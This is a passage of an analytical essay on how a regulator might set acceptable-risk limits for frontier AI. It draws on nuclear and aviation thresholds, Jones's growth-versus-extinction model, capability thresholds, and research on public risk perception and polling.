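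The definition of a peer causes more trouble, because with frontier AI "everyone with a stake" excludes almost nobody. Kovacic and Biggeri report that researchers who study citizen science have criticized the idea of an extended peer community as too generic. Other critics warn that if some members have much more power than others, the process can make existing solutions look more democratic than they are. Funtowicz and Ravetz themselves asked whether people who ignore evidence are legitimate peers. They answered that traditional science has always included such people and has maintained quality through a shared ethical commitment to integrity. But scientists acquire that commitment over years of training and have reputations to lose, while lay reviewers may have only two days, and a lobbyist may be representing a client's interests.

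In *Post-Normal Science*, Kovacic and Funtowicz accept that unequal influence and old grievances can divide these communities, but they offer no test for membership. The regulator can partly avoid the problem by judging contributions instead of people. A nurse who works for the developer may still be right about the isolation beds. Anyone could then submit an objection that specialists can check, and the 18 reviewers would choose which objections the specialists must answer.

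Open review also lets people manufacture doubt, as tobacco companies did about the dangers of smoking. A developer could pay experts to question every sign of danger, and its opponents could pay others to question every reassurance. Doubt helps the developer if the regulator permits release until someone proves a danger, and it helps the opponents if the regulator refuses release until someone proves safety.

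Kovacic and Biggeri reply that post-normal science does not excuse sloppy work and should integrate uncertainty into science rather than weaponise it. Ravetz likewise stresses that the movement will succeed only if it is committed to integrity. These replies describe honest doubt but don't help a reviewer tell it from dishonest doubt. Requiring dissenting experts to disclose their funding and say what would change their minds should deter the laziest attempts to feign doubt. A well-funded group could still meet both requirements, so the regulator also needs a deadline after which it will decide even if disputes remain.

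The philosopher Patrick Stokes worries that criticism of this kind can lead people to deny that science has any special authority, which encourages them to reject climate science or refuse vaccines. According to Kovacic and Funtowicz, post-normal science recognises that a complex problem can have several legitimate descriptions, which is different from rejecting truth. They consider the idealised picture of science just as harmful, because politicians who present a difficult political choice as a technical puzzle expose science to capture by political agendas.

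Both sides are predicting how people will react, and neither has much evidence. Jörg Friedrichs thought wider participation had turned climate scientists into "stealth advocates", and he compared them with energy security researchers, who had kept their reputation for neutrality. But climate policy was also far more controversial, which could explain the difference even if wider participation had no effect.

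*AI Risk Skepticism* proposes a narrower option that a regulator could adopt if it fears losing scientific authority: juries of scientists from outside the field who would evaluate the evidence for a particular claim. Such a jury would have less reason than the specialists to protect assumptions common in the field, and it could check the statistics, which most lay reviewers cannot. But it would be less likely than lay reviewers to notice that the specialists had left out understaffed hospitals. The regulator could send the jury the lay reviewers' technical disputes, such as whether the specialists were right to average two rival accounts. The lay reviewers could then say whether the jury's answer addresses their question.

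## Setting a limit on acceptable risk

Once the reviewers have finished with the factual brief, the regulator has an estimate, say a 1 in 10,000 chance over five years that release causes an attack that kills a thousand people. It still needs a limit to compare this with. The earlier examples included the assumption that the citizens would accept anything below 1 in 10,000, but no explanation of where such a number might come from. Regulators of other hazards have inferred limits from risks that people already run, adopted fixed numbers, required companies to reduce risk until further reductions would cost too much, or weighed costs against benefits. Each of these methods contains a value judgment, even though they all look technical.

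### Risks that people already run

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed using accident statistics to set the limit. He assumed that past records reveal how much risk society will accept for a given benefit, and that these preferences last long enough to guide later decisions. He drew on miners' wages and a few activities such as driving, flying and using electricity, and suggested that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also suggested that the risk they accept rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, and that the death rate from disease serves as a yardstick for other risks.

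If the cube law held, a model with twice the benefit of another could carry eight times the risk. But Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reworked Starr's data and found that the law depended on how he had handled it. Because miners earn most of their wage for the work rather than the danger, Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for the work, and the cube became roughly a straight line. The voluntary activities fitted a power of 1.8 better than a cube. The line for involuntary risks had only four points, and Starr had assigned no benefit to one of them, natural hazards. Without it, the other three fitted a sixth power. On those figures, doubling the benefit would justify about 3.5 times the voluntary risk, or 64 times the involuntary risk. The two lines also cross, so no single ratio relates voluntary to involuntary risk.

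Otway and Cohen did not trust their own curves either, because moving one point would change them greatly. Starr had valued electricity at about $1,000 per American per year by estimating how much the economy would shrink without it. The combined output of the electricity, gas and sanitary industries was only about $100 per person.

Starr attached caveats to his results that later users often dropped. Better data might correct his curves, but it would not justify inferring what risks a regulator may ask people to accept from the risks they have tolerated. A miner may take a dangerous job because the town offers no other. Americans drove more as driving became safer, but while car travel grew about sevenfold, their real disposable income grew about fourfold, so many of them may have started driving because they could now afford a car. People also act on the risks they believe they face, while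 accident records measure only the actual risks. Anyone who uses the record to set a limit is judging that past trade-offs were fair enough, and informed enough, to repeat.

### Limits for planes and reactors

Most regulators adopt a number instead, often one that another industry already uses. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

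The unit of a risk limit matters as much as the number. A limit per flight-hour suits planes because a crash mostly kills the people on board. If the regulator applied a limit of one in a billion to each hour that an AI model is in service, it would permit about one catastrophe every 114,000 years. If it applied the same limit to each hour of each person's use, and a million people were using the model at any moment, it would permit nearly nine a year.

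Regulators also have to decide whether to limit the risk to each person or the chance of a large accident. Limits on individual risk are fairly uniform, and many regulators use 1 in a million per year. Limits on large accidents vary far more. According to Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Dutch nuclear rules set the limit at 1 in 100,000 per year for an accident with 10 deaths and 1 in a billion for one with 1,000 deaths, so an accident 100 times as deadly has to be 10,000 times as rare.

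The regulator's estimate of 1 in 10,000 over five years is about 1 in 50,000 per year. In a country of 50 million people, an attack that killed a thousand would kill any given person with a probability of 1 in 50,000, so each person's yearly risk is about 1 in 2.5 billion. Four existing limits would treat the model as follows:

| Limit | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below | The regulator's estimate | Result |
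|---|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear, risk to one person | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 2.5 billion | Broadly acceptable |
| British transport of dangerous substances, 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 50,000 | In between |
| Dutch nuclear, 1,000 deaths | 1 in a billion | No separate figure | 1 in 50,000 | Unacceptable |
| Swiss installations and tunnels, 1,000 deaths | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 50,000 | Unacceptable |

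A regulator that copies a limit therefore copies somebody else's judgment about how much worse it is for a thousand people to die together than separately. It also copies a judgment about the value of the activity the limit was set for. The limit for tunnels, for example, was not set with medical research in mind. When the US Environmental Protection Agency surveyed such standards before regulating vinyl chloride, it found no single level of risk that was acceptable in every case.

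### How much to spend on safety

Between the two British nuclear limits, a company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". This principle comes from a 1974 British law. The company usually has to keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one is "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. Critics find the principle vague and fear that it encourages excessive caution. Its advantage is that a company can't stop improving safety just because it has met a numerical limit.

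Cost-benefit analysis sets a stricter test for safety spending, since a measure has to be worth at least what it costs. Suppose an extra safeguard would eliminate the 1 in 10,000 chance of the attack, preventing 0.1 expected deaths. At $10 million per death avoided, a typical American figure, the safeguard is worth $1 million, so it passes the test only if it costs no more than that. Under the British principle, the developer would probably have to install it at $2 million and might have to at $5 million, depending on what the regulator considers gross. Engineers can estimate the cost and the reduction in risk, but the word "grossly" expresses a view about how far safety should take priority over money.

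Few regulators have used systematic cost-benefit analysis to decide what level of risk is acceptable. The main exception Koessler and colleagues found is shipping. Regulators there looked at aviation to work out how much benefit should outweigh one death, and they measured benefit by company revenue. For AI, this measure would leave out most of the value of a scientific discovery, which often earns little for the company that made it possible. It would also give little weight to benefits for people who can't pay much, such as a cure for a disease of poor countries. Analysts must also assign a monetary value to a life, decide how much people not yet born should count, and choose a margin for error in the estimates.

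### Accepting options rather than risks

In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) reject the idea of a universally acceptable level of risk. They argue that people accept options rather than risks, and choose an option because they prefer its mix of risks, costs and benefits to the alternatives. An unchanged risk can therefore stop being acceptable when somebody offers a safer way to get the same thing.

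Suppose full release of the model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack, while restricting it to accredited laboratories lowers the chance to 1 in 100,000 and preserves 90% of the medical benefit. Many citizens would choose the restricted release, even if they would have accepted full release as the only alternative to a ban. If the restriction preserved only 10% of the benefit, some of them would prefer full release. A limit of 1 in 10,000 can't reflect either preference, because both options meet it. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) makes a similar case against exempting risks considered too small to matter. Even a tiny risk may not be worth taking if the technology brings no benefit, and whoever decides whether to take it should consider the views of the people exposed.

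The argument seems right about how people choose, but it leaves out one use of a limit fixed in advance, which is to constrain a developer that has already spent billions on a model. That developer will find reasons why the alternatives are worse, such as a rival about to release something more dangerous. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes conventional risk management as a sequence in which organisations choose their criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before anyone analyses the risk itself. The regulator can keep most of the advantages of both approaches by fixing a ceiling early and comparing the options that fall below it. The ceiling should be high enough that few citizens would want to exceed it for any realistic benefit. Otherwise it will rule out options before anyone has compared them.

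### A risk shared by 8 billion people

The British nuclear figures apply to the risk each individual faces, which works well enough when an accident can reach only a limited number of people. If 10,000 people live close enough to a reactor to face a 1 in a million yearly risk of death, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 per year, or one per century.

If an AI system had a 1 in a million chance each year of killing everyone, each person would again face a yearly risk of 1 in a million, at the edge of "broadly acceptable". But with 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000 a year. At the upper limit of 1 in 10,000, it would be 800,000 a year, and the chance of extinction over a century would be about 1%.

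An expected 8,000 deaths a year may describe the loss poorly, because the deaths would all come at once and leave no one to learn from the mistake or have children. Suppose 100 million people a year would otherwise be born for the next 10,000 years. Extinction would then prevent a trillion lives, and a 1 in a million chance of it would mean a million fewer expected lives, more than a hundred times the 8,000. Evidence about AI can't settle whether those lives should count. Many people would say they make the loss much larger. Others hold that failing to come into existence harms nobody, so only the 8,000 deaths count, along with whatever the living had hoped to leave behind.

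A person who cared only about staying alive would have no reason to treat this risk differently from living near the reactor. The reasons to be stricter all concern other people, so a limit on individual risk leaves out those reasons. The Dutch rule for large accidents, by contrast, is too strict when extended to 8 billion deaths. It would allow a yearly probability of only about 1 in 64 billion trillion. Nobody could show that an AI system met that limit, so the rule would amount to a ban.

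### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones applies cost-benefit analysis directly to human extinction, asking how large a chance of it would be worth taking for faster economic growth. In his simpler model, society chooses how long to run an advanced AI. Each year of use makes each person's consumption grow at a rate g and brings a probability δ (delta) that everyone dies. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). If humanity survives, each person's consumption stays at c for ever.

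Let u(c) be the well-being, or utility, that a person gets from consuming c in a year, with death counted as zero. Society should choose T to make e^(−δT) × u(c) as large as possible. One more year of AI adds g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the extra utility from a little more consumption. It also costs δ × u(c), the chance of losing everything. The best moment to stop is when the two are equal. Dividing both by δ × c × u′(c) gives the main equation,

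v(c\*) = g ÷ δ,

where c\* is consumption at the stopping point and v(c) is u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)). This v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The size of the population and the discount rate, which sets how much less the future counts than the present, both cancel out.

Jones takes the value of life for a 40-year-old American to be about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so v, the ratio of these two yearly figures, is now about 6. If AI brings 10% growth at a yearly extinction risk of 1%, g ÷ δ is 10, and society should run the AI until v reaches 10. If the yearly risk is 2%, g ÷ δ is only 5, and society should never start. Jones calls both risks "completely made up", but the example shows how much the answer can depend on δ.

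How long it takes v to reach 10 depends on the curvature of utility, written γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption stops mattering. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, however rich people already are. When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. With a yearly risk of 1%, Jones gets these results:

| Curvature (γ) | Growth in consumption before stopping | Years of use | Total chance of extinction |
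|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

With γ at 1, a one in three chance of extinction is worth accepting for a 55-fold rise in living standards. With γ at 2, people have 6 units of utility today and could never have more than 7, so they have much less to gain by taking the risk.

In a richer version, society faces the entire extinction risk once, when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and the average lifespan is 100 years. With AI, consumption grows at 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and the average lifespan may also rise to 200 years. The figures below are the largest extinction risks that would be worth taking.

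| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and 200-year lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and 200-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Because utility has a ceiling, even infinite consumption would justify only a 7.1% risk. Moving from 6 units of utility to the ceiling of 7 would justify a risk of 1 in 7, or about 14%. But ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway, and on Jones's figures this halves the gain from adopting AI.

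Longer lives change the result because extra years don't run into the ceiling. Jones discounts future utility at a rate that includes the death rate. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% lowers the discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a constant stream of utility worth a third more. Society could then accept a risk of about 25% even if consumption didn't grow any faster, and faster growth accounts for the rest of the 29.0% and 26.5% in the table.

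### Facts and values in Jones's model

The model is useful to the regulator because it makes most of the assumptions explicit, so that citizens and specialists can divide them up.

| Assumption | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Growth with and without AI | Factual | Economists can be right or wrong about it |
| Chance of extinction (δ) | Factual | The answer doesn't depend on anyone's values, though nobody can measure it |
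| Death rates with and without AI | Factual | Medicine will show whether lives get longer |
| Value of a year of life today (v = 6) | Mixed | People's behaviour provides the figure, but using it for public decisions is a choice |
| Curvature (γ) | Mixed | Researchers can study how people gamble with money, but not how society should weigh a richer future against none |
| Discount rate | Mostly evaluative | It says how much later well-being should count |
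| Adding up everyone's utility | Evaluative | It treats extra people as a gain and ignores who gets what |

Suppose everyone agrees on a 10% chance of extinction and 10% growth, with no change in life expectancy. People who put γ near 1 should favour adopting the AI, because 10% is below their limit of 35%, and people who put it at 2 should oppose it, because their limit is 4.9%. If the second group came to believe that AI would double life expectancy, its limit would rise to 29.0% and it should change sides, even though its values had not changed. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, whose median estimate was 0.12%, should favour adoption at every setting in the table.

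Curvature (γ) is the easiest of the mixed assumptions to mistake for a fact, because economists often take it from a standard range. In the model, when γ is 1 or less, it is optimal to accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and notes that economists mostly use values above 1. Finding it unappealing is reasonable, but it is a moral judgment, and it helps justify a number that then determines how much risk society should take.

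### Objections to treating extinction this way

Jones himself raises the objection that the model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and he accepts that accounting for this in the model could lead to stricter limits.

Giving the future more weight does not reliably make the model more cautious. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the limit for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not lengthen lives, but rises from 30.4% to 91.2% if it does. At the lower rate, halving the death rate cuts the effective discount rate from 0.55% to 0.05%. The future with AI then counts for 11 times as much, so an 11-to-1 gamble on it looks worthwhile. Few people would choose a nine in ten chance that everyone dies so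 that any survivors could live to 200. The result reflects division by a number close to zero more than it reflects what we owe to later generations.

People also can't choose separately whether to take this gamble, as they could in an ordinary market, because everyone would share an extinction. Jones points out that the poor have more to gain from growth, so they should be willing to run larger risks. With γ at 1, someone who consumes a tenth as much as the average American values a year of life at about 3.7 years of consumption instead of 6. When g ÷ δ is 5, that person should want to run the AI and the average American should not. Adding up utilities would settle the disagreement, but it leaves out whether the losers consented and whether the gains from growth would ever reach the poor.

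Estimates of the value of life are also doubtful at this scale. Economists usually infer them from small differences in risk, such as the extra pay for a slightly more dangerous job, so they have the same problems Otway and Cohen found in Starr's use of miners' wages. If a worker accepts an extra $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, that doesn't show the worker would accept a one in three chance for any amount of money.

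Finally, the model includes few options, and Jones acknowledges that it leaves out spending on safety and waiting until the AI is less dangerous. A blog post with almost the same title, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends the model to include a pause. A correction to its code in 2025 showed that some pause is best under certain assumptions. Fischhoff's argument is especially relevant here, since 4.9% may be the most society should risk if the alternative is never to adopt the AI, but it is far too much if ten years of research would reduce the risk to 0.1%.

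These objections count against using the model's percentages as limits, but not against using the model to find out which assumptions divide people. Jones says he isn't trying to give an exact answer.

### From a limit on risk to a limit on capability

Even a well-chosen limit on risk is hard to enforce, because inspectors can't observe the probability of an attack. Koessler and colleagues therefore distinguish a risk threshold, which limits how likely and how severe a harm may be, from a capability threshold, which sets what an AI system may be able to do before its developer must add safeguards. A compute threshold, based on the amount of calculation used in training, is an even rougher proxy for risk, so they would use it only to select models for closer examination.

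Developers mostly set these limits themselves at present, and they have tended to use capability thresholds. Tests can measure capabilities much more reliably than anyone can estimate risk, but capability is only one cause of harm. Harm also depends on how many people want to carry out an attack and how well society would cope. A threshold that ignores these factors can be too strict, and thresholds for different dangers can allow very different amounts of risk. Koessler and colleagues recommend choosing a risk threshold first, using it to set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds until risk estimates improve.

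Connecting the two requires a risk model, an account of how a capability could lead to harm. Suppose the citizens accept a new AI model adding at most 1 in 10,000 to the chance of a successful attack over five years. Intelligence agencies expect 20 groups to attempt one, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without the AI model. The existing risk is 20 ÷ 100,000, or 2 in 10,000. If the AI model multiplies each group's chance by k, it adds (k − 1) × 2 in 10,000, so the citizens' limit allows k to be at most 1.5. If success in a laboratory trial rises in the same proportion, testers can check whether the AI model makes novices more than 1.5 times as likely to succeed.

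The threshold depends heavily on the number of groups, which the testers don't know. With 4 groups it would be 3.5, and with 100 it would be 1.1. The biology trial described earlier put the effect of mid-2025 models at about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. That whole range is below 3.5, which would be reassuring if that were the threshold. But the range includes values above and below both 1.5 and 1.1, so the trial couldn't show whether the models met either of those limits. Citizens who see only the final rule, "no more than 1.5 times", can't tell whether it is strict because they were cautious or because the agencies expect many attackers. The regulator should publish each step, apart from details that would help an attacker. It should also expect to revise the steps, because Ziosi and colleagues consider methods for anticipating misuse of frontier AI immature, and because what a system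 can do depends partly on the tools and instructions people give it.

Risk thresholds also give developers a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate separate stages of an attack, such as obtaining a pathogen and releasing it, so that nobody can easily manipulate the overall estimate. They would also let risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. For example, a developer that crossed one might have to notify the regulator or run more tests. This is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it gives more discretion to whoever makes the final decision, and citizens should know that their limit may not be binding.

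### Absolute and marginal risk

The example limited what the new model would add, which is its marginal risk. The regulator could have limited the total chance of an attack instead, which is the absolute risk. Suppose models that rivals have already released multiply each group's chance of success by 1.4, and the new model would raise this to 1.6. The total chance of an attack would then be 2 in 10,000 with no AI, 2.8 in 10,000 with the rivals' models, and 3.2 in 10,000 after release. With the same limit of 1 in 10,000, the result depends on the comparison:

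| What the limit applies to | Risk over five years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk after release | 3.2 in 10,000 | Refuse |
| Risk added, compared with a world without AI | 1.2 in 10,000 | Refuse |
| Risk added, compared with a world that has the rivals' models | 0.4 in 10,000 | Permit |

An absolute limit makes little sense in this case, because the risk was already above it before anyone built an AI model. The regulator would have to refuse even a model that had no effect on attacks. Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger. They would state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. For a danger that only AI creates, such as a system that escapes human control, the risk without AI is zero. The two approaches then differ only if other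 AI systems already pose the same danger.

Choosing the baseline for marginal risk involves a value judgment about responsibility. Comparing a new model with its rivals seems fair to its developer, which didn't create the existing danger. But if ten developers in turn each add 0.4 in 10,000, they all stay within the limit while the total rises by 4 in 10,000, four times what the citizens would have allowed any single model to add. The problem gets worse if a developer may also include in the baseline models that it expects its rivals to release. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

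The regulator could instead cap the risk that all models together may add after a fixed date. American regulators of rocket launches made a similar change when they replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast) with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A shared cap for AI would stop small increases from adding up unnoticed. It would also make permission to impose risk scarce, so the regulator would have to decide whether the first developers to apply may use the whole allowance or must leave some for a later model that might do more good.

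## Asking citizens how much risk they will accept

Whichever kind of limit the regulator adopts, its number is supposed to come from the 100 citizens. This assumes that each of them already has a figure in mind, which psychological research since the 1970s on how people judge risks makes doubtful. People care about features of a risk that a probability and a death toll leave out, and their answers depend a good deal on how they are asked.

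### What people count besides deaths

In a 1987 article in Science, the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed a decade of research in which people ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, put nuclear power first, and so did a group of college students. Fifteen risk specialists put it 20th. Only the specialists' rankings corresponded fairly closely to annual deaths from each activity.

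The lay people considered nuclear power the riskiest activity on the list even though they knew that it killed few people. When researchers asked them to estimate how many people each activity killed in an average year, both groups gave nuclear power the lowest figure, so overestimating deaths does not explain their rating.

To find out why, the researchers had people rate each hazard on qualities such as whether those exposed could control it. Ratings on many of the qualities were correlated. Slovic called one cluster "dread", which included lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. Another cluster covered hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to cause harm or poorly understood. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted the government to reduce it. A biological attack that used a frontier model would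 score high on almost every quality in both clusters.

Officials disagree about what to do with such findings. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has warned that governments that follow public fears will spend money where it saves few lives. That is a serious problem, and specialists can correct some of the beliefs that contribute to dread. For example, a citizen who thinks that any attack would kill millions may be mistaken. But a better death count would not answer the objection that patients in rich countries would get the benefits while an epidemic would hit poor countries hardest. The regulator can correct the mistaken belief without dismissing this objection. It also shouldn't assume that all 100 citizens will react to dread in the same way. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg pointed out that Slovic's strong correlations come from averages over many people, and that the same qualities explain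 much less about why individuals differ.

Even someone who cares only about deaths has to choose how to count them. Slovic's best-known example, which he took from the physicists Edmund Crouch and Richard Wilson, is American coal mining between 1950 and 1970. Accidental deaths per ton of coal fell sharply, but deaths per worker rose slightly, because machines let each miner dig far more coal. In an invented example, 1,000 miners dig a million tons and two die. Later, 400 miners dig the same amount and one dies. Deaths per million tons have halved, but deaths per thousand miners have risen from 2 to 2.5.

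Whether mining became safer depends on the measure. A government that needs a certain amount of coal has reason to count deaths per ton, and a union has reason to count deaths per worker. Both figures are accurate, and more data would not show which one to use. The regulator has the same choice. If the number of people using the model doubles while the expected deaths from misuse rise by half, the risk per user, which a developer would naturally report, falls by a quarter, while the risk to a resident who never uses the model rises by half.

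### Answers that depend on the question

Economists usually assume that people have stable preferences, which a well-designed question can reveal. Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in 1971 with 173 students and several pairs of bets. One bet was nearly safe, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was riskier, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two had almost the same average payoff, $3.95 and $3.94.

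The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and later gave the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Someone who prefers the safe bet should want at least as much money for it as for the long shot. But 127 of the 173 students, or 73%, put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. People seem to focus on the odds when they choose and on the size of the prize when they set a price. The bets were hypothetical, but Lichtenstein and Slovic later found much the same pattern among gamblers who played for their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

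Psychologists call such preferences constructed, because people work them out while they answer and use whatever the question makes prominent. The answers aren't arbitrary, though. The two bets were worth nearly the same, so a reversal cost the students little, and people easily prefer a smaller risk when the benefit is equal. The effect matters most when a choice is close or unfamiliar, and few of the 100 citizens will have weighed medical research against the risk of biological attacks. They may reach a different decision if the regulator only asks them to name an acceptable probability than if it asks them to choose between approving and refusing the model's release.

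Citizens may also have trouble telling very small probabilities apart. In 2001 Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman described an imaginary chemical plant and told each participant one of three probabilities of a deadly accident: 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. The groups' average ratings of the plant's safety did not differ reliably, although the highest risk was 100 times the lowest. The regulator's specialists also disagree by a factor of 100, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, and the decision to release the model depends on which is right. Citizens shown only one of these figures might react much as they would to the other.

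Better presentation can help. Kunreuther and colleagues found that people did tell the probabilities apart when they had detailed comparisons with familiar dangers, such as car accidents. Also in 2001, Phaedra Corso, James Hammitt and John Graham asked Americans what they would pay for car safety devices that reduced the risk of death by different amounts. People who saw no visual aid did not reliably offer more for a larger reduction. When people saw the risk as marked dots in an array of 25,000, their offers rose nearly in proportion to the reduction. But somebody still has to choose the comparison. A citizen who reads that an attack is less likely than being struck by lightning will probably feel calmer than one who reads that it is more likely than dying on a given flight. The factual brief should therefore include familiar risks both above and below the estimate.

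### Surveys of the AI risk people would accept

Very few surveys have asked people how much risk from AI they would accept. Many polls from 2025 and 2026 ask whether AI is dangerous or whether companies should slow down, but hardly any ask whether a stated benefit would justify a stated level of risk.

The clearest exception is an Australian survey of 933 people, whose technical report dates from November 2025 (UQ, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*, 2026). *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which kills about 150 people a year. In the survey, 80% favoured delaying advanced AI by 10 years if that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would have waited even 50 years. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return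 for solving climate change and adding 20 years to people's lives.

Noetel concludes that AI poses risks far beyond what the public will tolerate. The answers about delay support this, but the others are harder to reconcile. If 94% wanted aviation-level safety and only half refused the 1% gamble, at least 44% of the sample wanted that level of safety but didn't refuse the gamble. Yet a 1% chance of a catastrophe that killed only a million people would mean 10,000 expected deaths. The most likely explanation is that the aviation question mentioned no benefit, while the gamble offered an enormous one. People may accept options rather than risks, as Fischhoff argued, in which case neither answer alone shows how much risk they will accept. The delay may also have seemed a small sacrifice, because the question gave it in years and didn't say which treatments people would go without in the meantime.

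Other polls describe a trade-off without saying how large the risk is, and small differences in wording seem to matter a great deal. In December 2025, 8 in 10 American voters wanted a careful approach and 2 in 10 wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. In a poll that ended on 20 September 2026, 73% said safe and responsible development was more important for the United States, and 23% said staying ahead was, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

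A poll for the news site Politico a few days earlier gave a much closer result. According to Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency, 43% would accept America falling behind other countries if safer systems required it, and 37% would take the risk to lead. This question mentioned a drawback of safety, and support was 30 percentage points lower than the 73% in the other poll. Different firms ran the two polls, and a fifth of people in the Politico poll were undecided, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Still, a regulator that quoted only the 73% would probably overstate how much people are willing to give up for safety.

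In a conjoint experiment, respondents evaluate invented proposals that differ in several features at once, and researchers infer how much each feature matters to them. Respondents don't have to state an acceptable risk as a number. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports one such experiment from December 2025 in seven countries, including Brazil, China, India and the United States. The proposals differed in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether public or private bodies would be in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. The researchers also varied the risks and benefits they described, and applied the proposals to workplaces, policing and warfare. The strength of people's preferences differed between countries and between uses, which is a reason to doubt that a society has one tolerance for "AI risk" that a regulator could apply to every model.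 But "safety" was only a label for a policy's objective, so the experiment couldn't show how much safety people would give up for a given amount of innovation.

### Surveys of how likely people think a catastrophe is

Reports on public opinion often mix surveys of how much AI risk people will accept with surveys of how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. Someone can think a disaster is unlikely and still refuse to run the risk, or think it fairly likely and accept the risk for the benefits.

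In an early poll in June 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, the median about 15% and the mean 26%, and an estimated 13% of adults would have said exactly zero. In an earlier survey, which offered verbal categories instead of percentages, an estimated 66% had called this outcome "not at all likely". The change of format is a much more likely explanation for the difference than a change of opinion. Rethink Priorities warned that people might not understand what their percentages implied.

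Later polls show more alarm, though they used different questions. The Politico poll surveyed 2,064 adults, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), and 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll in which 33% saw a high risk of extinction.

Such answers may not reflect what people would do. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, while only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some of these voters may not care, as the title suggests, but some may have felt that voting could not change the outcome, and others may have ticked "likely" without much thought. A regulator that used the 27% to measure risk tolerance would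 have to guess which explanation was right.

### Experts and the public on the same scenarios

Experts and citizens may disagree about AI because they expect different things to happen, or because they care differently about the same things. Philipp Brauner and colleagues measured both in a 2026 article in AI & Society. About 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts considered 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. They rated how likely, risky and beneficial each one was, and how good or bad it would be overall, which the researchers called its value.

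On average, the experts thought the developments more likely, less risky, more beneficial and better overall than the public did. Among the public, ratings of risk predicted the overall value people gave a development about half as strongly as ratings of benefit did. Among the experts, they predicted it about a third as strongly.

Suppose everyone rates a use of AI at 60 for risk and 25 for benefit. Ignoring the rest of the calculation, the public's score would be 25 minus half of 60, or −5, and the experts' would be 25 minus a third of 60, or +5, so the two groups would reach opposite verdicts from the same ratings. This is some evidence for the premise that specialists have no special authority over values, because their weighting differs from other people's and nothing in machine learning shows that it is better. However, the weights are statistical patterns across many statements, and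 nobody in the study chose them. Academics who have made AI their career may also view it more favorably than other people do.

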